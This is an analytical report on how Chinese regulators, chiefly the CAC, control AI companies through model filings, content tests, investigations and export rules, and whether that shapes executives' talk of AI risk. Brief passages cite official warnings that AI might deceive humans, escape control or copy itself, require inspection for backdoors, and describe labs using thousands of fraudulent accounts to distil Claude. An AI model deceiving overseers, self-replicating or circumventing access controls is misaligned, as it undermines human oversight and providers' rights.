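# State leverage over Chinese AI companies and what their executives say about AI dangers

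## Who has power over Chinese AI companies, and what is being asked

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it must submit the underlying model to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and wait for the CAC to accept the filing. Officials also have a say in whether the company can sell shares or license its model to foreign customers. If a founder with a pending filing is asked at a conference whether AI could kill everyone, the officials deciding whether to accept the filing may hear the answer.

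The question is whether this dependence changes what the heads of Chinese AI companies say in public about the dangers of AI. Such an effect is easy to suspect but hard to establish, because the filing rules govern what models say and do not address executives' public statements. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes specialised CAC teams that audit models, focusing mostly on how reliably a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Anyone who claims an effect on executives' speech therefore needs evidence beyond the rules themselves.

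### The authorities

The CAC is both a state body and a Communist Party body. It makes rules, issues licences and imposes fines under its state name, and its Party name is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) cites a 2018 notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, which described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda apparatus, and according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The CAC also oversees a fund that takes "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in digital companies, according to The Diplomat's *In a League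 of Its Own* (2023). A regulator with this background plausibly cares about what prominent people say in public, but this doesn't establish whether it cares about what they say on AI risk.

Its officials also have wide discretion. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in a New York share offering. According to DigiChina, no Chinese law then required DiDi to get approval for the sale. Eight days later the CAC published a draft rule that would require a review before some foreign listings. The review of DiDi ran for more than a year, well past its normal time limit, and ended in a $1.2 billion fine. The CAC withheld the full decision, citing national security. DigiChina suggests that DiDi may have angered the regulator by going ahead with the sale after the regulator had asked for a delay.

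A founder who knows the DiDi story has little reason to feel safe speaking in interviews merely because no filing rule mentions them. Few decisions are published, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has ever lost its filing over a careless remark.

Several ministries hold powers of their own:

- The Ministry of Commerce administers controls on technology exports and speaks for Chinese companies in trade disputes.
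- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and telecoms.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led the national AI plan of 2017, at a time when, as Singer and Sheehan tell it, the CAC had only a marginal role in AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, gained influence over AI policy after 2022, when growth was weak and the leadership wanted Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT.
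- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.
- The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the securities regulator, has to clear a mainland company's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong or abroad.

These bodies sometimes conflict. On 9 September 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson dismissed American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The Party-run Global Times carried the statement in Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Within two weeks, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude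 models, had accused of routing sensitive user data to Claude. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the CAC summoned all seven Chinese labs in Anthropic's report, which it can do without a court. The account of the investigation comes from unnamed people. If it is right, the CAC was questioning companies that the Commerce Ministry had just defended, and an executive who pleased one of these bodies might not have satisfied the other.

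### The companies

Nine companies matter most here.

| Company | Founder or head | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | Unlisted; Liang steers it, with state-owned telecoms operators among the minority investors |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Unlisted as of September 2026, when it had applied to list in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | Tang Jie, founder; Zhang Peng, chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong; local government funds invested before the listing |
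| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive; Joseph Tsai, chair | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | Pony Ma, co-founder, chair and chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Baidu | Robin Li, co-founder, chair and chief executive | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Liang Rubo, chief executive; Zhang Yiming, founder | Unlisted; its founder, staff and outside investors own it |
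| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei, founder and chief executive | Unlisted; employees own nearly all of it through a union body |

Calling DeepSeek "state-backed" reveals little about how much power the state has over it. The company first took outside money in June 2026, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). There had been speculation that a state chip-investment fund would lead the round, but Liang instead put in around 20 billion yuan personally, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. State money arrived in the next round, later the same year. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, and company registration records name the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds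 Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the investors in that round together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through one partnership, and that China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the round. If stakes follow contributions, China Mobile owns roughly 1.3% of the company. Unless that stake carries special rights, it gives China Mobile no obvious way to tell Liang what to say.

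Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, needed officials more urgently because it wanted their approval for a Hong Kong listing that could raise $3 billion. It applied confidentially, and China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that it first had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China to secure that approval. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also describes this restructuring, in which the company unwound an overseas holding company. The timetable for the listing still depended on regulators after the restructuring.

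The companies in the table probably differ a good deal in how much official displeasure could hurt them. Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, and Alibaba from shopping and cloud computing. Either could survive a late model launch, though officials can also pressure them through those businesses. Officials have fewer ways to put pressure on a start-up with one family of models and a pending share sale, but a single refusal could do it serious damage. If dependence on the state affects what executives say, founders in Yang's position in the autumn of 2026 should give the most guarded answers.

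Chinese AI executives may not have given many answers to examine. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) introduced the founders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang, rarely appears in public. Thorbecke wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (November 2025) that Liang's last public appearance had been a meeting with Xi in February 2025. His silence could reflect fear of the regulator or a dislike of conferences.

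### Four terms

*Catastrophic risk* here means the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example if a terrorist used an obedient model to design a pathogen.

Both terms leave out most of what "AI safety" used to mean in Chinese policy. Singer and Sheehan write that it largely meant content control until late 2022. Senior academics with government ties then began to argue for attention to catastrophic risks, and in 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. The CAC went further that September, warning in version 2.0 of its AI safety governance framework that AI might become self-aware, escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek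 AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*).

The Chinese state does not appear to forbid founders from talking about AI dangers. A founder who told the conference that humans might lose control of AI would be repeating something the regulator has published. It may still be risky for a founder to call the company's own product dangerous, or to say that China should slow down, as several American AI leaders urged their own industry to do in 2026. Unlike a general warning, such statements bear on a pending filing or a national policy.

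*Leverage* is the power to grant, delay or withdraw something a company needs, and officials can have it without using it. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that authorities had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Even before any decision, the companies knew they could lose foreign business.

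*Self-censorship* means holding back a statement for fear of a penalty, without having been told to. An executive who says nothing about extinction because the idea seems silly, or to protect sales, is not self-censoring. Silence looks the same from the outside whatever the motive, which is the main reason that showing the state has leverage over executives does not prove they are self-censoring.

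### Three grades of evidence

Writers often conflate claims about Chinese state influence that differ greatly in strength. It helps to distinguish written rules, reported instructions and inferences from incentives.

A written rule is a text that an authority publishes and companies must follow. The main example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC issued in July 2023 with the National Development and Reform Commission and five other agencies. The April 2023 draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, large companies led by Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text was softer. Companies that depend on the CAC can evidently disagree with it and win concessions, though in this case they did so privately and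 over the burden of compliance.

A reported instruction is an order or request that journalists attribute to officials but that no authority has published. Travel is the best-documented case. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discouraging leaders of AI companies from visiting the United States and its allies unless they had to. RNZ's summary (2025) adds that those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and to brief the authorities afterwards on whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in the main technology hubs had issued warnings, but that there was no official ban. The restrictions had tightened by September 2026. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get permission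 before even a short trip abroad.

Reports like these deserve weight, particularly when separate newsrooms reach similar findings a year and a half apart, but they can leave unclear who gave an order. When news came out in 2025 that DeepSeek was restricting its employees' travel, The Decoder pointed out that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the government or from DeepSeek's own management. Travel restrictions also don't directly restrict speech, although an executive who has to account for every foreign meeting may well speak more carefully at the next one.

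What a company stands to lose can suggest how its leaders will probably behave. DeepSeek reportedly evaluated the dangers its models might pose and did not publish the results. Chang and Hsiao cite an explanation from Sarah Sun, who directs a Singapore nonprofit called AI Governance Exchange. She says Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model with known risks. That is sensible, but it combines pressure from the state with pressure from investors. If companies stay quiet because they fear losing investors, state leverage explains little of their silence.

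The same problem affects a case from July 2026, when Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that observers read the refusal as a sign of Beijing's caution. The visitors arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improper use of Anthropic's models, so a company lawyer could have advised against the meeting without instructions from any official.

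The published judgement that comes closest to the founder's position at the conference is also an inference. Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025 that Chinese AI companies had been fairly free to set their own policies on frontier AI safety (the risks of the most capable models), and that they "may now be more hesitant" to depart from the Party's unspoken norms. Singer and Sheehan know the field well, and their caution was appropriate given what was known at the time.

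## Filing a model with the regulator before it can be launched

The duty to file an AI model with the CAC comes from three sets of rules that took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. None of them creates a licence for chatbots, but scholars disagree about whether officials treat the filing as one in practice. If officials only register models, they have little to withhold from companies, and so less leverage over them.

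### Three sets of rules and one phrase

The oldest rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or news item a user sees next. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, traces the filing system back to these rules. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 about guiding AI companies through the process. Article 24 of the recommendation rules applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could sway what many people think or help them organise. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish about the algorithm. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

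Rules on synthetic content, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", followed in late 2022. They kept the phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation but required more companies to file. As the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains, Article 19 requires filings from both the company that runs the service and the supplier of the underlying technology. One company can be both. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer ERNIE app and website and another for the ERNIE-based products it builds for business customers.

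Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers of generative services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file under the recommendation rules. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

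Public access triggers the duty to file. Under these Measures, a laboratory could train a model capable of designing a pathogen without filing with the CAC, as long as it kept the model away from the Chinese public, while even a weak chatbot needs a filing if anyone can use it. What counts as public access is not always clear. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret it broadly and sometimes include products meant only for businesses.

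Read literally, the rules only require companies to notify the regulator. Article 17 refers providers to the recommendation rules, which give them ten working days from the start of the service to file, so a company could launch first and file afterwards. By 2024, however, the CAC had kept the old algorithm filing and added a second, harder procedure for generative models, in which officials tested a model before the public could use it. Regulators had no settled name for the new procedure. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers told Bit Wise.

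The final Measures softened the April 2023 draft's requirement that a model's output be true and accurate. Later test documents require providers to take technical measures to reduce errors, and a model can pass the main test of its answers even if one in ten sampled answers contains something on the official list of risks.

It is less clear whether companies gained on procedure. The draft referred to an existing security assessment for new technologies and applications, dating from 2018, which involved the police as well as the CAC. Article 17 of the final text mentions only "relevant state provisions". Companies ended up dealing with the CAC alone, which was presumably a relief. But the final text no longer specified which assessment they had to pass, and the CAC could design a new one as it went along.

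### One chatbot's route to a number

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has trained a language model and wants to open it to the public as a chatbot. The city government's filing guide sets out the official steps, and lawyers' accounts describe some of what happens between them.

The start-up would normally begin with the old algorithm filing on the CAC's website. It submits details of the company, waits for officials to accept them, and then submits a signed commitment, a safety self-assessment and a description of the algorithm for publication. Lawyers described this stage to Bit Wise as largely a formality. They disagreed about whether the company then applies for the model filing of its own accord or waits for the CAC to ask.

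Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* recommends that companies talk to officials informally before the security assessment starts, because regulators may comment on the assessment report or ask for changes even though the company writes it. The Guangzhou guide gives a telephone number for questions about filing in Guangdong province and asks callers to say which company is filing.

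The start-up then reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects a form. With the form it has to submit:

- a description of the model, its training data and how the company moderates content
- a security assessment report
- the user agreement and privacy policy
- the rules that human annotators followed when labelling data
- the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions
- test accounts, some with the company's extra moderation switched on and some without it

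The last item lets officials test the model without the extra moderation, which customers can never do. They can then see whether the model itself has learned to avoid a subject or a filter is blocking its answers.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, also requires three signatures on the assessment report when a company does its own assessment. The managers responsible for the safety and legal parts sign, as does the company's legal representative, who is often the chair or chief executive. An executive who later answers questions in public about AI risk may therefore have personally vouched to the regulator for the product's safety.

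Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or the model to address their comments and resubmits. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described repeated rounds of fine-tuning (further training to adjust the model's behaviour) until the CAC was satisfied. Some said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. Others said provincial offices only pass documents up, which may be true in some provinces but doesn't match the Guangzhou guide.

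Once the provincial regulator is satisfied, it sends the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. A model that passes receives a filing number. One that fails at this level has to go through the filing again, so an objection from the central CAC sets a company back further than one from the provincial regulator. The guide sets no deadline for either review.

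The provinces seem to have started without a common published procedure. Shanghai's office issued its announcement on accepting filings on 30 April 2024 (Mok 2024, *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*), eight months after the CAC began accepting models.

In the last step, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds the model to a public list. Its notice for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), records 133 new filings and a change to the details of one existing filing. Companies update their models far more often than that, so either most updates need no formal change to a filing, or companies make a new filing for a substantially new model. Under the 2024 technical document, providers are expected only to have a way to repeat their own safety assessment after an important upgrade.

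### Building on a model that someone else has filed

A travel company that wants a chatbot on its website can pay to send its customers' questions to a model that another company has already filed. It then needs only a registration. The local CAC office handles the registration and issues a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The Guangzhou guide lists much of the same paperwork as for a filing, but not the security assessment report, which is probably the most laborious part.

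An application can be registered only if the model it relies on has a filing, because the 2024 technical document bars providers from building a public service on a third party's unfiled foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt). A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the process by using a foreign model that hasn't been filed in China. For a company like DeepSeek or Alibaba, a filing allows other developers to build public services on its model, in addition to letting the company run its own chatbot. If the CAC withdrew the filing, developers with registered applications built on that model would presumably have to find another one.

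Applications already in use must show the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, according to the CAC. App stores are beginning to check the paperwork too. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page where developers declare their filings for mainland China. The requirement covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must supply the information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to supply it for existing ones. A developer using another company's technology may also have to show an agreement with that company. These checks may make it harder for small developers to skip the filing process unnoticed.

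### What a model has to pass

The TC260 document of February 2024 sets the numerical requirements for the tests. Companies test their own models or hire an outside assessor, and officials refer to the document when judging the results. Some of the companies that have to pass the tests helped write them, including Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek joined the drafters of the national standard that followed in 2025. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either document.

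Each tested item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

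| What the company tests | Minimum size in the 2024 document | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 random items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | Bank of 2,000 questions; three samples of 1,000, checked by hand, by keyword and by a classifier | 90% free of listed risks in each sample |
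| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Before any of this, the company has to screen each source of training data and reject any with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly. Each of the eight "core values" risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each type of discrimination at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has a lot of choice over the other 7,500. The main question bank also focuses on core values and discrimination, which account for 850 of the 1,130 questions required by its category minimums.

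The last two rows of the table work together. The must-answer bank is meant to stop companies from making a model politically safe by having it refuse every question that mentions China. It covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and revolutionary martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model has to answer nearly all of these questions, but the test of its answers still penalises replies that harm the state's image, so it must have learned acceptable answers to pass both tests.

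The numbers are less precise than they look because they depend on judgements, such as whether an answer about a famine harms the image of the state. The company writes its own question bank, but officials test with their own unpublished questions, so a model could score 99% on the company's test and still run into problems at the provincial office. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content to be that office's main concern.

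A model that misses a mark isn't automatically rejected either. The company records that it does not conform, gives the reason and explains what it plans to do, and the report's overall conclusion is then that the model "partially" meets the requirements. The technical document doesn't specify what officials must do with a partial result, so they could accept the model or send it back.

A full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded the 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks, the sizes of the keyword list and question banks, and the pass marks for training data and for answers. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every type of output, including images, audio and video. Companies must also inspect models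 regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. But providers can now decide how many illegal entries trigger action against a user, which the 2024 document had set at three in a row or five in a day.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

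### The clause on long-term risks

One sentence in the 2024 document comes close to addressing catastrophic risk. Under it, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, exercise caution about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the use of AI to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons. This was notable in a compliance document in early 2024, and it means that a Chinese company filing a model that year had official guidance that mentioned self-replicating AI.

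However, the clause had no test attached. It appears in the fourth chapter, among the general provisions, and the security assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a company could report full conformity without having done anything about deception or self-replication. The list of 31 risks does not mention loss of control, and the closest it comes to a weapons category is a ban on promoting terrorism.

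The 2025 standard has no such clause. Its drafters may have dropped it because nobody could measure compliance, or because they expected other documents to cover the subject. The CAC's safety framework of September 2025 lends some support to the second explanation, since it warns about AI that escapes human control. But the test that decides whether a product can launch does not cover loss of control, so studying catastrophic risks does not help a company pass it.

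### Is a filing a licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted in Bit Wise, give nearly opposite accounts of whether companies need a licence to launch a model. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, writes that regulators came to treat the process as a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied a model was safe.

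Reading Zhang as describing the registration of applications and Sheehan the filing of models only partly reconciles their accounts, because Zhang refers to companies registering a security assessment report, which registration does not require. Zhang's lawyers may have had in mind the provincial stage, where a company submits its assessment to a local office. Procedures were also changing quickly, and Bit Wise warns that one company's experience could differ from another's, or from its own three months earlier.

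Sheehan's account fits the evidence better on the filing of new public models. The Guangzhou guide and the lawyers both describe officials testing a model and sending it back if they dislike what they find. The company gets its filing number only at the end. The process can still look like mere registration, partly because, as one of the lawyers said, a company can't really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again until it passes. The CAC publishes only successes, so there is no public list of refusals.

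In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and estimated that about 45% had completed the filing. Officials were not necessarily blocking the rest, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had completed the filing, about 56% of the other models would have done so.

The first approvals also suggest that filing is more than notification, though not conclusively. According to Conventus Law, 11 providers completed their filings as a single batch on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Companies that only had to notify a registry when they were ready would not normally all finish on one day, so someone probably chose the date. But the speed suggests that the regulator was not determined to hold the industry back. The companies and the CAC must have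 done much of the work before the Measures came into force, and the CAC evidently wanted some chatbots on the market soon.

### Apple's two-year wait

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024, but had still not launched it in China in the spring of 2026. *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026) reports that a software fault briefly let some people in China download and activate the features in March 2026. Apple fixed the fault and said the service remained unavailable pending regulatory approval.

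Apple's caution is good evidence that, in practice, providers need approval before they launch. Apple can afford excellent legal advice and had strong commercial reasons to launch, yet it kept the product out of the world's largest smartphone market. If a provider could launch and then notify the CAC within ten working days, Apple would have had no need to wait for approval.

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services for phones had completed their filings. The notice names Apple's first, and the others came from Samsung and the Chinese companies Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026) reproduces the notice, which uses the ordinary word for filing. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes the same event as regulatory approval.

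Twenty-five months passed between Apple's announcement and the filing, partly because Apple had to prepare a version of the product for China. Its application date isn't public, so it's unclear how much of that time the CAC took. It also isn't clear that Apple was singled out, since according to Caixin the CAC had never before cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, and Huawei received its filing number on the same day as Apple.

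A gap in the rules may account for part of the delay. The 2024 technical document has no section on models that run on the device itself, where a company can't watch every exchange from its own servers. The 2025 standard added one, which requires such models to have a built-in security module that screens output against a keyword list, keeps safety logs and updates its settings whenever the device goes online. The logs must be available by upload or by export from the device. Apple could not have designed for these requirements with any confidence before 2025, and they took effect only in November 2025. Later applicants had an easier time, or at least a precedent to follow. The CAC accepted three more phone services in September and October 2026.

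None of this rules out a political motive. Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor for much of the period, and a regulator that wanted to keep an American company waiting could have done so without giving a reason. The case shows that the CAC can keep a major product off the market for a long time, but not why the CAC took so long.

### What the totals suggest

Most companies have an easier time with filing than Apple did. The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by the end of 2024, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (MLex, 2025) gives the same year-end total, with 238 of the filings made that year. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245.

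| Period | New filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August to December 2023 | 64 | 16 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| January 2025 to October 2026 | 943 | 43 |
| September and October 2026 alone | 133 | 67 |

The number of filings accepted began to rise during 2024, from about 15 a month up to August to 28 a month afterwards. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and cut its cost to companies. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had said that the agency was struggling with the volume and considering a lighter process for less risky models. The CAC now accepts more than three times as many filings a month as it did in 2024. Some of the increase probably comes from a quicker review, though the agency may also have more testers, or companies may have learned to submit models that pass the first time.

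Registration also reduces the number of full model filings. Local offices registered 105 applications in all of 2024 and 224 in September and October 2026 alone, and none of these needed a full filing.

The regulator accepts 67 filings a month, or about three every working day, so the typical filing must be fairly routine. Senior officials can't be weighing the politics of each one, and a small company with an unremarkable chatbot and a competent compliance team can probably expect to receive a filing number. Zhang's lighter picture of the process is therefore partly right, even if the word "register" understates the testing.

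Accepting many filings doesn't limit what officials can do to a particular company. The CAC accepted more than 900 services between August 2024 and August 2026, a period that covers most of Apple's wait, and a hold on one important filing would not show up in that total. Officials have more reason to look closely at a new flagship model from Alibaba or Moonshot than at a customer-service bot. A delay of a few months would also hurt the flagship's developer more, because competitors would release better models in the meantime.

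Even the company may not realise that officials are deliberately holding up its filing. They can ask for another change to the model without formally refusing the filing, and the company may not know whether the request was really about the model.

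## Investigations, export approvals and other permissions after launch

A filing number lets a company launch a chatbot but gives it little protection afterwards. The CAC can still question the company's staff, demand changes or take the chatbot offline. Other authorities decide whether the company can license its model abroad or sell shares outside the mainland, and some executives reportedly need permission to travel.

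### What the CAC can do without a court

The Interim Measures and China's wider laws on cybersecurity and data give the CAC several ways to act against a service that is already running:

- It can summon people. Under the Cybersecurity Law, national and provincial officials can call in a company's legal representative or most senior manager when they find a serious security risk.
- It can inspect a model. The provider has to cooperate and, if officials ask, explain where its training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works.
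- It can issue a warning or a public criticism, and order the provider to fix a problem by a set date.
- It can suspend a service if the provider refuses, or if officials consider the case serious.
- It can have an app withdrawn from app stores.

A company can challenge a penalty in court. But the penalty normally stays in force during the case, and the company would be suing the body that decides on its next filing.

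On 4 July 2021, two days after opening a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. Existing customers could still book rides, but DiDi could not sign up new ones until January 2023. This was very expensive for DiDi, even with its established customer base. An AI start-up whose users readily switch to better chatbots might not survive a similar restriction.

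Officials publicise some summonses. On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced that it had called in Nvidia, the American chipmaker, to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips. But the largest known round of summonses to Chinese AI companies became public through unnamed sources.

### The September 2026 investigation

The episode began on 8 September 2026, when US law enforcement and intelligence agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on a large scale, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. The Chinese government publicly took the companies' side. At a press briefing on 9 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington not to smear China and called for cooperation, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

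A day later, on 10 September, Anthropic published its own report, which was 154 pages long. In it, Anthropic said seven labs had been relaying their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Stan puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million and Moonshot for about 23 million, both between May and July. DeepSeek accounted for more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

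Anthropic mainly complained that competitors were copying its model. Chinese officials worried instead that sensitive information could reach an American company if a police officer or an engineer at a defence supplier typed it into a Chinese chatbot that silently passed it to Claude. Sputnik's summary of the reporting mentions military, police and corporate data, and possible breaches of China's data security rules.

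The CAC reportedly summoned all seven labs and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and ordinary staff to find out how serious the leak was. Alibaba was not the focus, although it had by far the most exchanges. Jing Yang, one of the two reporters who broke the story, explained that Anthropic's report had detailed examples involving DeepSeek and Moonshot. A regulator looking for leaked user data would sensibly start there, so the choice need not reflect favouritism towards Alibaba as a national champion.

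Only the public exchange between governments is official. Reports of the summonses, the office visits and the choice of targets come from The Information, which relied on people with knowledge of the matter. Stan and Sputnik add detail but repeat that account, so they don't confirm it. On 22 September the investigation was still open, the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The CAC does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

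If the account is right, a foreign competitor's report set off an investigation of these companies within two weeks, and having made a filing did not protect them. The timing was particularly bad for Moonshot, which was waiting for another regulator to approve its share sale. But the investigation was about data, and nothing in the reporting suggests that officials asked anyone about their public statements on AI risk. An executive could reasonably have concluded that such statements were not a priority for the CAC.

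### From the July talks to the October draft

Chinese officials also became more protective of the country's AI technology during 2026. In April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. The Straits Times reported that the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

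The Commerce Ministry then led the talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that became public in July. Three people described the talks to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times. Only one of them mentioned some of the most severe proposals, saying officials had discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the people said the scope was still undecided and the limits might apply only to future models.

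OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, gives a narrower account. Two people involved said the ministry had consulted companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Foreign customers could still have used the models online. The limits would have particularly hurt Z.ai, whose founder, Tang Jie, has argued publicly for open models.

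On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that was milder than either account. Commerce Ministry Announcement No. 48 (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a banned one at all.

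The proposed export bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. Software that helps people find security flaws would be restricted rather than banned.

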